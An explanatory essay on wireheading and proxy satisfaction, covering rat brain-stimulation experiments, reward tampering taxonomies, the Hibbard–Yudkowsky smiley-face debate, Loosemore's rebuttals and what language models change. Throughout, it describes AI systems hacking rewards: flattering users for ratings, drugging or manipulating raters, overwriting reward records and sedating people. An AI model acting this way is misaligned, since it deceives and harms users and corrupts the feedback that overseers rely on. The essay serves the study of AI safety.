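# Wireheading and proxy satisfaction: why a capable AI might prefer substitutes for human happiness

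## What do wireheading and proxy satisfaction mean?

Wireheading means getting reward or pleasure by acting on the mechanism that registers it, instead of by getting the things the mechanism normally responds to. The clearest case is an animal that presses a lever to send current into its own brain. The word comes from science fiction, and AI researchers borrowed it for machines that interfere with their own measure of success. Proxy satisfaction is broader and occurs when a system satisfies the measure its designers chose without bringing about what they wanted the measure to track.

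Together, the two ideas raise a worry about AI built or trained to make people happy. If developers can give the AI only a sign of happiness to work from, such as a smile or a good rating, drugged or simulated people might produce more of that sign than people whose lives are going well.

### Rats, electrodes and a word from fiction

In 1953 the psychologist James Olds, a new postdoctoral researcher at McGill University in Montreal, was putting electrodes into rats' brains to study an area that controls sleep, and one electrode missed its target. Thompson (1999), in *James Olds*, a memoir for the US National Academy of Sciences, quotes Olds's account of what followed. Whenever this rat entered one corner of a large box, the experimenter gave its brain a mild shock, and the rat kept going back to that corner. Olds could steer it almost anywhere by giving it a small shock for each step in the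 right direction. After 24 hours without food, the rat went onto a T-shaped platform with mash at the end of both arms and a shock available halfway down the right one. It learned to run to the halfway point and stop there, never going on to the food. Olds and Milner (1954), in *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area*, reported the finding. Peter Milner, a graduate student in the same laboratory, had taught Olds how to implant electrodes and stimulate the brain through them.

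In the better-known version of the experiment, the rat delivers the current itself. *Self-Stimulation of the Brain* (Olds, 1958) describes a small box with a pedal in front of its only opening. Because of that position, rats stepped on the pedal about 25 times in the first hour even with the current off, then five times an hour or less. When the pedal sent current to a rewarding site in the brain, they stepped on it 200 times or more in the first hour, and as often as 7,000 times an hour at the most effective sites. To measure the strength of the drive, the experimenters made rats cross a grid that gave them increasingly painful shocks to the feet. Well-fed rats running for brain current put up with far more pain than rats running for food after a day without it.

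Later accounts of what the rats gave up for the current go beyond these early data. Yampolskiy writes in his 2014 survey, *Utility function security in artificially intelligent agents*, that the rats lost all interest in food, water, sleep and sex, and died early. In Olds's data, one rat with an electrode in the hypothalamus, a region deep in the brain, pressed the lever more than 2,000 times an hour for 26 hours, slept, and then resumed at the same rate. A rat with an electrode in the septal area, further forward, pressed about 1,000 times a day whether the current was available for one hour or all 24. Later experimenters did see rats starve themselves when food and current were offered together for a limited time each day. So whether the current crowded out everything else depended on where the electrode was and how the experimenter arranged the choice. This matters because a good deal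 of later argument about machines draws on the image of a rat that cares only about the lever.

Pressing a lever doesn't prove enjoyment, either. The current may make an animal want more without giving it pleasure, and the same may be true of the human patients in whom doctors later placed electrodes. The *Wireheading* entry on the AI Alignment Forum, a site for research into making AI do what people intend, notes some evidence that reward and pleasure are distinct.

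The American writer Larry Niven used the idea in a detective story set in 2123. *Galaxy* magazine published it in January 1969 as "The Organleggers", and reprints use the title "Death by Ecstasy". The police find Owen Jennison dead in an armchair, grinning. In the opening, which AbeBooks' *Death by Ecstasy* page reproduces, a cord runs from a wall socket to a black cylinder on top of his head. Niven calls the cylinder "a droud, a current addict's transformer". According to SFF Remembrance's *Novella Review* (2025), Jennison starved to death while the device stimulated the pleasure centres of his brain, and the detective comes to suspect that somebody else hooked him up to it.

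The word "wirehead" seems to be slightly younger than the story. A contributor to the forum thread *Origin of "Wirehead"?* browsed the 1969 text and found only "current addiction", but found "wirehead" in Niven's "The Defenseless Dead" (1973). This was a quick check by one reader, and another contributor recalled the word from William Burroughs's *Naked Lunch* (1959) without looking up the page. Niven probably popularized the name, even if someone else used it first.

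### How the word moved to machines

AI researchers encountered wireheading before they had a word for it. In the late 1970s the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote Eurisko, a program that could change its own rules and goals in search of interesting discoveries. Yampolskiy recounts two failures. Some mornings Lenat found that the program had shut itself off overnight. It had altered its rules to value making no errors as much as making productive discoveries, and it could avoid errors by doing nothing. Another time, a rule arose that only looked for highly rated rules and added itself to the list of those that had proposed them, which soon gave it a very high rating. To prevent this, Lenat moved the code that computed the reward out of Eurisko's reach.

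Writers on AI have since used "wireheading" in both a wide and a narrow sense. Yampolskiy applies it to nearly any way of getting a reward without the productive behaviour that is supposed to earn it, including forged banknotes, paid-for product reviews, contraception and copied homework. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) reserves it for a system that tampers with the physical device that produces its reward. Even an abstract reward has to come from some such device, and a system that can act on the world at large might act on that device too. For example, a program that plays a board game might interfere with the sensor that counts the score. The paper treats this as one form of "reward hacking", its term for any clever solution that scores well but defeats the designer's purpose.

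Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) use different categories in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. They define reward tampering as improper influence on the process that computes or reports the reward, which excludes cases where a system exploits a badly chosen reward but leaves the process alone. Their examples include Olds and Milner's rats and a bug in some versions of *Super Mario* that lets a player run arbitrary code by making particular moves in the game, so that a capable enough program could in principle set its own score. Designers often use human feedback to train the program that computes the reward. Feedback tampering is improper influence on that training or on later updates, as when a machine writes its own update and installs a program that always gives the maximum reward. Corrupting the people who supply the feedback would also count.

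### One chatbot and four kinds of substitute

A company might ask users of its chatbot to rate each conversation from one to five stars. The company's target is for users to be well and satisfied. It cannot observe how millions of people are doing, so it trains the chatbot to get high ratings. The ratings are the proxy, the measurable thing that developers build or train a system to increase in place of the target. A learning algorithm converts each rating into a reward, a number it uses to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others.

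An optimiser is any system that searches for the actions or outcomes that score highest on some measure. The learning algorithm is one, since it searches among possible versions of the chatbot for one with high ratings. The trained chatbot may be another, if it chooses replies for the score it expects them to get. The definition of reward doesn't guarantee that the chatbot does this, or that any score it pursues is the reward.

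The proxy usually stays close to the target. Users give five stars to useful answers and one star to useless ones. But suppose a user shows the chatbot a poor business plan, and a candid review would earn three stars while praise would earn five. The algorithm reinforces the praise, and the system doesn't record the money the user later loses. Everitt and colleagues distinguish the intended reward, which would encourage the task the designers have in mind, from the observed reward, which the system actually receives. Goodhart's law is the general tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once somebody optimises it.

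A substitute is something that satisfies the proxy without being the target. Flattery still involves a real user who reads a real answer, but other substitutes can do without these. The simplest way to sort substitutes is by where they enter the chain that leads to the reward. In that chain, something happens in the world and affects a person, the person forms a judgement, and the judgement becomes a reward. Good help enters at the beginning and passes through every link. The company may also have replaced part of the chain with a detector, here a second model trained to predict the stars a user would give, because asking real people every time is slow and expensive.

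| Where it enters | Substitute | Example with the chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| At the person | (a) People altered by drugs, electrodes, breeding or persuasion | Users on a euphoric drug give five stars to everything |
| In place of the person | (b) Simulated or manufactured respondents | A million software "users" exist only to give top ratings |
| At the judgement | (c) Inputs that only trigger the detector | A string of nonsense gets a higher predicted rating than any real answer |
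| At the reward | (d) The reward record itself | The chatbot overwrites the stored scores with the maximum |

Altered people are the closest parallel to Olds's rats, but people can also be altered by persuasion, without physical intervention. Some of this may already be happening. Everitt and colleagues mention a hypothesis of the computer scientist Stuart Russell that social media algorithms influence users' emotional state to generate more "likes". They add that this would be a present-day case of tampering if the hypothesis is true and the intended task is to serve useful content. Yampolskiy quotes an extreme fictional case from a short story in the journal *Nature*, in which a superintelligence tells people that the living brain is not suited to constant pleasure and that "you need to be redesigned".

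Paid reviews are a familiar commercial example of manufactured respondents. They give the seller the sign of a satisfied customer without improving the product. A more capable system could do the same with programs that imitate users, or with simulated minds if those are possible. A simulated mind's five-star rating could count even if the mind enjoyed nothing.

A system that uses triggering inputs need not satisfy anyone, not even a simulation. Amodei and colleagues point out that neural networks which judge abstract qualities can be vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs constructed to make the network misjudge them, and that a learned reward function may give absurdly high values in some direction that no designer checked. Their simplest illustration is an office-cleaning robot that is rewarded for not seeing any mess and therefore shuts its eyes. Another example is the "delusion box"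 often used in formal models of tampering, an imaginary device that lets a system control its own observations. Overwriting the reward record acts one link further along the chain and bypasses the detector, which is roughly how Eurisko's self-crediting rule worked.

The sorting is rough in places. Flattery may only bias one verdict, or it may change what a user wants over some months, in which case it belongs in row (a). Cheating at school shows that one proxy can be attacked at several points. Yampolskiy's list of methods includes bribing a teacher, which corrupts the judge; copying a better student's work, which gives the judge a false input; and breaking into the school's computer, which changes the record.

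### Wireheading itself or wireheading people

An AI might wirehead itself or wirehead people, and the arguments for expecting each rest on different premises. A system that wireheads itself tampers with its own reward record or detectors. To expect this, one has to think that the system pursues its reward, or the reading on its detector, for its own sake. Self-wireheading need not harm people. Eurisko, for example, just stopped working, and Yampolskiy reports the view that nobody would have reason to pay for such machines, since they would have no interest in following orders. His survey also lists dangerous versions, including a machine that kills people because they might interrupt its reward and one that turns all available matter into memory to store an ever larger number.

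An AI that wireheads people may have no interest in its own reward. For example, an AI might aim to make people contented, observe the world accurately and leave its own code alone, but have a slightly wrong notion of contentment that counts a permanently sedated person as contented. Lenat's remedy of putting the reward code out of reach would not stop it. In this case, the argument needs the premise that a substitute fits the AI's goal at least as well as a flourishing person does.

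The chatbot example shows why people conflate the two. When users supply the ratings, they are part of the mechanism that registers reward, so drugging them both tampers with the feedback and wireheads them. Amodei and colleagues call this arrangement particularly concerning because it gives the system an incentive to coerce or harm the people who rate it.

The dominance claim is that, in a capable optimiser, a preference for substitutes would decide the outcome whatever other goals the system has. This is stronger than claiming that a system has some preference for substitutes, since such a system might still mostly do other things. The AI Alignment Forum entry first states that an AI "could" devote its energies to wireheading people in preference to any other goal, and a few lines later that a wrongly designed AI "would most certainly prefer" to do it. The entry credits the reason to the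 computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which is that exploiting the weak points in people's pleasure system takes much less work than giving people what they value. But this difference in effort is decisive only if the system scores a sedated person about as highly as a flourishing one and has no other goal strong enough to get in the way, and each of these conditions needs its own argument.

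## Would a machine that understands people accept fake happiness?

Many people object that a very intelligent machine would never make the mistake of permanently sedating humanity, because anything clever enough to drug everyone on Earth would surely know that its designers didn't want that. Researchers have argued about this objection since 2006, in a debate that began with a proposal for machines that love us.

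### Machines that love people

Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, usually wrote about computer graphics, but in *Super-intelligent Machines* (2001) he asked how to make machines safe once they are far more intelligent than people. He expected such machines within about a hundred years. He rejected fixed laws like those Isaac Asimov invented for fictional robots, because laws are always ambiguous and he worried about "a super-intelligent lawyer looking for loopholes". Any learning system needs values to guide what it learns, so he proposed choosing those values well instead.

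Under the plan, fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into more complex machines as their source of reward, positive for human happiness and negative for unhappiness. The complex machines could also learn to predict future happiness and treat the predictions as reward. The detector's output is therefore a proxy for the target, human happiness.

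Hibbard warned against reducing a machine's values to a single number, because a machine that maximised average happiness might learn to cause the deaths of unhappy people. His model for the machine was a mother who values each of her children and puts her energy where they need it. He also thought it very dangerous to give machines any values in their own interest. But he didn't discuss what a machine might do to the detector's inputs.

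In 2006 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a research fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI), circulated a draft chapter for a book on global catastrophes that used Hibbard's plan as an example of technical failure. Yudkowsky imagined a neural network trained to tell smiling faces from frowning ones, and asked whether it would classify a tiny picture of a smiley face as a human smile. If it did, a superintelligence that took its values from the network might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces, which would be triggering inputs for the network.

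In an email headed *Re: Two draft papers*, Hibbard (2006) objected that Yudkowsky had assumed a poor implementation. He argued that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, they will also be able to build hard-wired recognition more accurate than any living human's, and a molecular smiley face won't fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) called the scenario self-contradictory because it needs an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy that still can't tell a smiley face from a human face.

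Yudkowsky argued that intelligence would not lead an AI to correct its goal. "The AI *is* the code," Yudkowsky (2006) wrote in his first reply, *Re: Two draft papers*, and not, as people imagine, a separate reader that looks the code over and rejects it if it would do the wrong thing. While the AI is weak, it can't make molecular smiley faces, so its designers have no occasion to teach it that they don't count. Once it can make them, their enormous number far outweighs the designers' frantic frowns.

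A week later, in a second email under the same heading, Yudkowsky (2006) distinguished between discriminating and classifying, and most of the later argument depends on this distinction. Any computer can discriminate between two pictures by comparing their pixels and detecting that they differ. To classify them, it also needs a boundary between categories, which the pictures don't contain. Yudkowsky agreed that a superintelligence could discriminate between a smiley and a human smile, but denied that it would therefore classify them as its designers hoped.

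The two men seem to have had different machines in mind. In the 2001 plan, simple machines learn to recognise happiness first and a later superintelligence inherits the result, so its own better perception doesn't change what it values. In his 2006 reply, Hibbard assumed a recogniser built with the technology of the superintelligent era. That is a better plan, but it works only if the designers have such a recogniser before the system that uses it becomes too powerful to correct, and in 2006 nobody had one. Hibbard had already dropped hard-wiring by then. In a 2004 paper, he proposed that the machine should keep learning to recognise people and their happiness, guided by the agreement of the people it currently recognised.

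### Two ways to sort the same pictures

Yudkowsky's *Magical Categories* (August 2008) sets out the argument at length, beginning with a story about the US Army that he had heard in several versions and never traced to a source. Researchers took 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of them, and it then classified the other half perfectly. The Pentagon ran its own tests and found that the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. The story may be a legend, so it isn't evidence, but it illustrates how a system can pass an honest test on new pictures when those pictures share a flaw with the ones used in training.

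A black-and-white image 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels. Each pixel can be black or white, so there are 2^65,536 possible images, a number with 19,729 digits. A concept here is any rule that labels every possible image yes or no. Each image doubles the number of possible rules, so there are 2^(2^65,536) concepts.

A much smaller image, two pixels on a side, has four pixels, which gives 16 possible images and 2^16, or 65,536, concepts. If a teacher labels ten of the images, six remain, and 2^6 = 64 concepts agree with all ten labels. For any one of the six, 32 of these concepts include it and 32 exclude it, so the labels alone give no information about the images the teacher hasn't labelled. The same holds for the larger image. Each new label halves the number of remaining concepts, so reducing them to one takes a label for every possible image.

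Learning works in practice because learners have an inductive bias, a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others that fit the data equally well. Yudkowsky worried that the machine's bias might not match what its designers had in mind. He illustrated this with two small sets of pictures. The AI trains on three smiles, labelled positive, and on four frowns, two cats, a boat and a car, all labelled negative. After becoming a superintelligence, it sees eleven new pictures, two of which show molecular smiley faces.

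| Pictures | Label in training | Classification people want | Another that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three smiles | Smile | Smile | Smile |
| Four frowns, two cats, a boat, a car | Not a smile | Not a smile | Not a smile |
| One new smile | None | Smile | Smile |
| Two molecular smiley faces | None | Not a smile | Smile |
| Two new frowns, two cats, two galaxies, two nanofactories | None | Not a smile | Not a smile |

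Both classifications agree with all the training labels. Yudkowsky argued that people find the classification they want obvious because they use their own values to draw the boundary without noticing. Hibbard knew that molecular smileys aren't smiles because he knew he didn't want an AI to make them. Somebody with a different task, such as sorting artworks, might say the *Mona Lisa* is obviously smiling, although it is only paint.

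New technology also creates cases that no earlier labels could have covered. Yudkowsky's example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose life support was bitterly disputed. Labeled pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece wouldn't teach an AI whether ending her life support was murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in such a case wouldn't have affected the labels.

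The count is correct, but despite its size it shows only that success with new cases always depends on the learner's bias. It applies to cats as much as to smiles. Going by the count alone, no network could recognise a cat it had never seen, but networks do so routinely because their biases happen to suit the pictures people show them. Only experience with real learners can show how often their biases will go wrong, and whether they will go wrong about molecular smileys.

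Near the end of the essay, Yudkowsky also argues that the AI could go wrong without misclassifying anything. Suppose its concept of a smile covers exactly the facial expressions that Hibbard would call smiles. While the AI is weak, it can get smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is powerful enough, it can wire people's faces into permanent smiles and start copying them. The detector makes no error, since a forced smile is still a smile. Better recognition therefore doesn't fix the problem, which is the choice of smiles as a proxy for happiness.

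This is a stronger objection to a machine that values smiles than to the one Hibbard proposed, which would value happiness and use faces, voices and posture as signs of it. Yudkowsky thought the 2004 revision failed too. If people's agreement defines happiness, he argued, an AI could manufacture many things that its concept counts as programmers and have them agree that something easy to provide, such as hydrogen atoms, counts as happiness.

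### The error Hibbard admitted

During the 2006 exchange, Hibbard listed conditions that would make his proposal harder to attack, and Yudkowsky quoted them in his reply. The AI would count dead people as maximally unhappy, which removes the motive to kill unhappy ones. It would combine people's happiness in a way that gives it no reason to change the number of people, and it would give unhappiness more weight than happiness. Yudkowsky compared this to rearranging the deck chairs on the *Titanic*. Each condition blocks a particular substitute, but none prevents the AI from changing the people who are already alive.

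Six years later Hibbard reached the same conclusion on his own. In *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, Hibbard (2012) withdrew every version of the idea. By 2008 he had refined it into a social contract that required any mind with far more than human intelligence to value the long-term life satisfaction of all other intelligent minds. The error, he wrote, is that the AI would modify humans to make them easier to satisfy. He credited the general problem to the AI theorists Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey, and said that his own formal 2012 paper superseded the proposal. He still rejected the smiley-face argument, and called it "moot" now that he had admitted the true error.

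Hibbard's concession is a bigger problem for his proposal than the smiley faces are. The problem arises even with an AI that meets all his 2006 requirements, one that recognises satisfaction perfectly, can't be fooled by pictures, and values satisfaction. The people it has modified really are satisfied by the standard it received, so its perfect recognition gives it no reason to reject them. Any protection has to come from the goal itself, for example by giving weight to what people want before anyone modifies them.

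Supporters of a happiness-maximising AI have tended to respond to such cases by improving the definition of its goal. Yudkowsky's short encyclopedia entry *Happiness maximizer* outlines the usual sequence, in which the goal changes from smiley faces to pleasure, then happiness, then "true happiness", and finally doing what the designers mean. With each step, it gets harder to say that one should "just" program the AI to pursue the goal. The strongest defence of the view that an intelligent machine would reject fake happiness starts from the last step.

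### Loosemore and the dopamine drip

In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Richard Loosemore, who taught at Wells College, argued that the scenarios are incoherent. He criticised two examples besides the smiley faces. The psychologist Gary Marcus had written in *The New Yorker* in 2012 that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximise human pleasure might put everybody on an intravenous drip of dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain's reward system. MIRI had suggested in an FAQ that a superintelligence might rewire people to be happiest when sitting quietly in jars. Loosemore thought it absurd that a machine of unstoppable intelligence could believe benevolence might mean forcing people into something violently against their will. He noted that people would doubt the sanity of anyone who proposed this.

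Loosemore argued that a superintelligent AI would know its reasoning can go wrong, because its abstract concepts have vague edges, its probabilities may be off, and it has to cut many searches short for lack of resources. If the programmers told it that the dopamine plan came from a design error and conflicted with what they intended, it could go ahead only by replying that it doesn't care, because it has reached a conclusion and its conclusions are correct. Loosemore called this assumption the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". A machine that knows it is fallible but must act as if it were infallible contains a contradiction, and he expected such a machine to notice the problem and modify itself.

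In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the paper, Loosemore argues that an AI that ignored an inconvenient truth on this occasion had probably done the same throughout its development. If so, it could hardly have become superintelligent.

Loosemore blamed the scenarios on a particular picture of AI, in which a system reasons with explicit statements and pursues a written goal by maximising a number. He preferred what he called swarm relaxation, in which many simple elements adjust to one another until they satisfy many weak constraints as well as they can. The system's motives would work the same way and take in a lot of context, so one badly written goal couldn't control everything it did. He said there were no working human-level systems of the logical type, and he counted the world's roughly seven billion people as working examples of the swarm relaxation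 type.

Loosemore also defended a simpler safeguard, "checking code" that compares the AI's plans with what the programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2011 and found that an AI trying to maximise the programmers' satisfaction with its code might do best by rewiring their brains. Loosemore replied that an AI which must consult the programmers before it acts would have to consult them before rewiring them. In a web version of the paper, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that efficiency overrides every other directive, when a designer could easily give it a low priority.

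Loosemore is right about the order of events, since a rule that the AI must ask permission before every action forbids it to rewire the programmers without asking them first. But Yudkowsky's example was an AI that maximises approval. In the passage Loosemore quoted, the reason for rewiring the programmers is that it would satisfy them more than any change to the code could, not that it would be more efficient. The exchange therefore gives a reason to prefer a rule about permission to a goal of approval. The rule still has difficulties, because somebody has to define what counts as an action and what counts as asking, and the AI writes the description of the plan that the programmers approve.

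### Knowing what people mean and being moved by it

One of the first readers to comment on the longer version raised the main objection. Suppose the programmers try to write down benevolence but produce a quantity called B001, when they wanted B002. The reader asked why a superintelligent AI programmed to maximise B001 would change itself to maximise B002, even after working out that the programmers wanted B002. Loosemore answered that he had used "benevolence" in its ordinary sense, and that the reader was repeating the story his paper had rebutted.

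The objection still stands, because whether the dopamine plan is an error of reasoning, as Loosemore argues, depends on the AI's goal. If the goal is to give people what they mean by happiness, their horrified protest is very strong evidence that the plan fails, and an AI that ignored it would be reasoning badly. But if the goal is to maximise the amount of dopamine in human brains, the protest is evidence about the programmers, not about dopamine. Without any doctrine of infallibility, the AI can admit that it is fallible in all the ways Loosemore listed, check its work again, and correctly conclude that the drip will raise dopamine.

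The same distinction answers much of the point about growing up. An AI that ignores evidence about bridges will build bridges that fall down, so it will either learn better or stay incompetent. An AI with the wrong goal makes no mistake by its own standard, and it will look well behaved as long as pleasing people is its best way to raise their dopamine. Loosemore's point still holds in part, because a wrong goal would probably cause smaller oddities before a catastrophe, and developers could notice them. How much this helps depends on whether the system has chances to misbehave in small ways while developers can still correct it.

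Rob Bensinger, a writer associated with MIRI, put the distinction into the title of a 2013 essay, "The genie knows, but doesn't care". The essay answered an article in which Loosemore had made much the same case. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the Historical Value Misspecification Argument*, quotes its central point. Programmers write the first version of the AI's goal without fully understanding human values, and their imperfect understanding continues to cause the AI's actions long after the AI understands those values completely. They can't avoid this by telling the early AI to become friendly once it is clever enough, because they would have to express "friendly" in code too. Barnett also corrects the common misreading that the genie disobeys. It cares about exactly the objective it received and is indifferent to the intention behind it.

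Humans show that a mind can work like this. A MIRI research agenda that Barnett quotes points out that people who learn why evolution made sex pleasurable don't then find contraception abhorrent. They understand the process that produced their desires but keep the desires. This is awkward for Loosemore in particular, because people are his examples of flexible, context-sensitive intelligence.

Bensinger's reply proves that a system could understand what people want without having it as a goal. Designers who have such a system might still be able to use its understanding. They could try to build an AI whose goal refers to what people mean, as Loosemore suggested, and his argument would mostly be sound for such an AI. The standard answer in 2013 was that a system would develop this understanding only after it had become too powerful to redesign.

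### What language models settle

Language models changed this part of the dispute because they acquired a good grasp of human concepts while still far from superintelligent. Barnett made this case in October 2023, using GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. MIRI's writers had described a problem of "value identification", which is to pick out valuable outcomes for an advanced AI. GPT-4 gave reasonable answers to ethical questions, and it usually did what its users intended even when their literal words differed. Barnett argued that developers would therefore soon be able to ask a model whether an outcome is good and get an answer about as reliable as an ordinary person's. He didn't claim that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that MIRI had ever expected AI to be incapable of understanding them.

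Yudkowsky commented that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what a human would approve of. He thinks the hard part is shaping what the AI prefers. In May 2024 he added a preface making the same point to his older essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. In the essay, a machine that can alter probabilities is asked to move someone's mother as far as possible from the centre of a burning building, and the building explodes. He explained in the preface that the complexity of human values matters because it affects how much a designer must get the AI to want. Barnett replied that he had never made the claim Yudkowsky was answering.

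The order in which AI abilities arrived matters more than who believed what, though much of this quarrel is about the latter. One of Yudkowsky's colleagues conceded, in a remark Barnett quotes, that the two of them hadn't expected AI to reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 before it could match humans in general science. Yudkowsky's 2006 reply to Hibbard had assumed a similar order, in which the AI is weak while people train its concept of a smile and meets the difficult cases only when it is too strong to correct. Today's models can already discuss those cases, and people can still retrain them. This makes Hibbard's 2006 plan, with an excellent recogniser ready in advance, far more realistic than it was then.

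Some later readers conclude that language models have refuted "Magical Categories". One of them asked a model about molecular smiley faces and found that it didn't mistake them for the real thing. Another pointed out that neural networks trained on records of games can now play chess, though Yudkowsky had mocked the idea of making a chess player by training a network on winning and losing sequences of moves. Defenders answer that a model trained to get high ratings would reject the smiley faces anyway, because human raters like that answer. This is true, so the answer reveals little about the model's motives. But to give it, the model must have learned what raters like, which is the kind of complicated, value-laden category that Yudkowsky said labelled examples couldn't convey. So the critics are right about learning, since real learners have turned out to have much better biases than the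 essay led its readers to expect.

One limit on this conclusion is that language models learn from far more than labels. Their training text includes people's reasons, their arguments about strange cases, and many essays about molecular smiley faces. A model that answers correctly about smileys may therefore have seen the case before, and a better test would use a case nobody has written about. Another limit is that the evidence concerns judgement, and a correct judgement protects people only if the system acts on it.

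In the comments under Barnett's essay, a sceptic observed that one can write a short program that dials a random phone number and asks whoever answers what is good, yet nobody thinks this would solve the problem of controlling a superintelligence. Others replied that the comparison is unfair to language models. A stranger on the phone is slow and lacks context, whereas designers could build a language model into the AI, where it would share the AI's understanding of the situation. This is a fair answer to the charge that a language model would be useless, but it leaves open whether the AI would act on the model's judgment or look for ways around it.

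Knowing and caring may also not be as separate in language models as they are in the story of the genie. Another commenter asked what reason there is to say that GPT-4 only predicts human preferences and doesn't have them. Stephen McAleese pointed out that developers in one well-known project built their reward model, the detector that scores answers during training, out of a pretrained language model. It should therefore start with that model's knowledge of people, which Hibbard's simple recognisers lacked. Vojta Kovarik went further and said that current models do care about our preferences, and that the dispute was always about whether powerful systems would care robustly. They would have to care about the right thing and not just about approval, have no competing concerns such as accurate prediction, and stay that way under much stronger optimisation. Whether human concepts become a trained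 system's motives depends on how training works, and a good answer to an ethical question is weak evidence that they have.

Language models also partly address the error Hibbard admitted in 2012. A developer could ask a model in advance whether an AI should re-engineer people to make them easier to satisfy, and a model with ordinary human judgement would object. This helps if the AI needs the model's approval before it acts, but not if its reward depends on how satisfied people are afterwards, because the modified people would report that they are delighted. A good record on the questions people normally ask also doesn't guarantee that the model will judge every plan correctly. A powerful optimiser would compare an enormous number of possible outcomes and propose the highest-scoring one, which may be one of the few that the model gets wrong.

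## Why would the best-scoring outcome be a substitute?

Yudkowsky's example of forced smiles shows that an AI could classify everything correctly and still choose a substitute. If the AI looks for the highest-scoring outcome on some measure, it may choose one that its designers never pictured when they chose the measure. The mathematics supports this argument, but only under conditions that real systems may or may not meet.

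### Perverse instantiation and edge instantiation

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers a programmer who wants a future AI to promote happiness and needs a function for it to maximise. He calls one possible failure "perverse instantiation", in which the AI does what the programmer asked, but the most effective way to do it is destructive and unforeseen. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary for an online reading group on the book, lists this among "malignant" failures, which involve human extinction and allow no second try.

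An essay on the website of IEET, a technology-ethics institute, describes Bostrom's examples. An AI with the goal of making people smile might, like Yudkowsky's AI, force their faces into a grin. If the programmers forbid it to interfere directly with facial muscles, it could stimulate the part of the brain that controls them. If the goal is to make people happy, it could put electrodes into the pleasure centres of their brains and leave them running.

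Arbital's *Edge instantiation*, an article in an online encyclopedia to which Yudkowsky contributed, explains why such results might be typical. Yudkowsky's molecular smiley faces are tiny because that allows the largest number of them, and the goal didn't specify a size. The article credits Stuart Russell with the general observation that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. For example, an AI that maximised human safety would reduce human freedom to zero.

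A maximiser picks an extreme case of what counts as a "smile", whereas an AI that picked at random would often pick an ordinary smile. The vagueness of the word is therefore only part of the problem. If the designers forbid one extreme, the maximiser picks another. In Arbital's version of the sorcerer's apprentice, an AI that has to fill a cauldron floods the building. When its designers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it uses its 50 kilograms to build other machines that flood the building.

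People may underrate this danger because they don't search for solutions the way a powerful optimiser would. Arbital's *Missing the weird alternative* suggests that human brains skip options that break the usual patterns of experience, and people rarely see problems solved with tiny molecular objects. This explains why designers might overlook a strange solution, but it doesn't show that a strange solution will score best.

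### What a fixed budget buys

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to people in *Humans Are Almost Never the Most Efficient Solution*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are answering people who expect an AI that values art, truth or simplicity to keep humans around as a source of it. They use symmetry as an example. Human bodies are symmetrical and humans make a lot of car wheels, but an AI that valued symmetry could rearrange the same atoms into far more symmetrical objects. Even if only humans fit its peculiar idea of symmetry, the people alive today wouldn't be the most symmetrical humans possible. The AI might clone the most symmetrical person, or engineer a more symmetrical one, and store the copies using as few resources as possible.

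They compare this to poultry farming. People keep chickens because they have no more efficient way to make eggs, but factory farms focused mainly on egg count keep the birds in very unpleasant conditions. Farmers have also bred hens that lay faster than those of a thousand years ago, and some modern meat chickens grow breasts so large that they can't walk.

The parallel is strongest for a measure like egg count, which is unrelated to the animal's welfare. A measure of human happiness or approval is closer to the target, and a flourishing person scores much better on it than on a measure of symmetry. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI would treat people well if it cared about their welfare directly, as some consumers care about chickens. For a happiness proxy, then, the outcome depends on how high each option scores for the resources it uses.

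Suppose an optimiser has 1,000,000 units of resources, and its only goal is to maximise the sum of respondents' satisfaction scores, each from 0 to 10. The figures in this example are invented.

| Option | Cost each | Score each | Score per unit of cost | Total if it gets the whole budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flourishing person | 100 | 8 | 0.08 | 80,000 |
| Sedated person | 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 500,000 |
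| Simulated respondent | 0.1 | 5 | 50 | 50,000,000 |

The simulated respondent gets the lowest score of the three, but it needs so few resources that it scores far more per unit than the others. Each unit of resources that goes to a flourishing person instead of simulations lowers the total by 49.92 points, so the best-scoring plan contains no flourishing people. For flourishing people to score highest per unit, the designers would have to get the score of a simulated respondent below 0.008 and that of a sedated person below 1.6. If they only banned simulations, the optimiser would put all its resources into sedation.

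The result uses three assumptions:

- **The score is linear.** The ten-millionth respondent adds as much as the first.
- **The choice of actions is wide.** The optimiser can really obtain sedated people and simulations at these prices. A chatbot that can only choose its next reply can't.
- **Nothing else has any weight.** The optimiser doesn't care about the people themselves, or about anything else that would make it hold back.

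Diminishing returns or a second preference could change the plan, and a trained AI may well have both. The example also treats the score as fixed, but designers would try to change it if they saw ten million simulated respondents appear.

### When a high score is mostly error

A real proxy also contains error. Its score can be written as value plus error, where value is how well the outcome serves the target. Optimising for a high score selects for both, and how much value results depends on the distribution of the errors.

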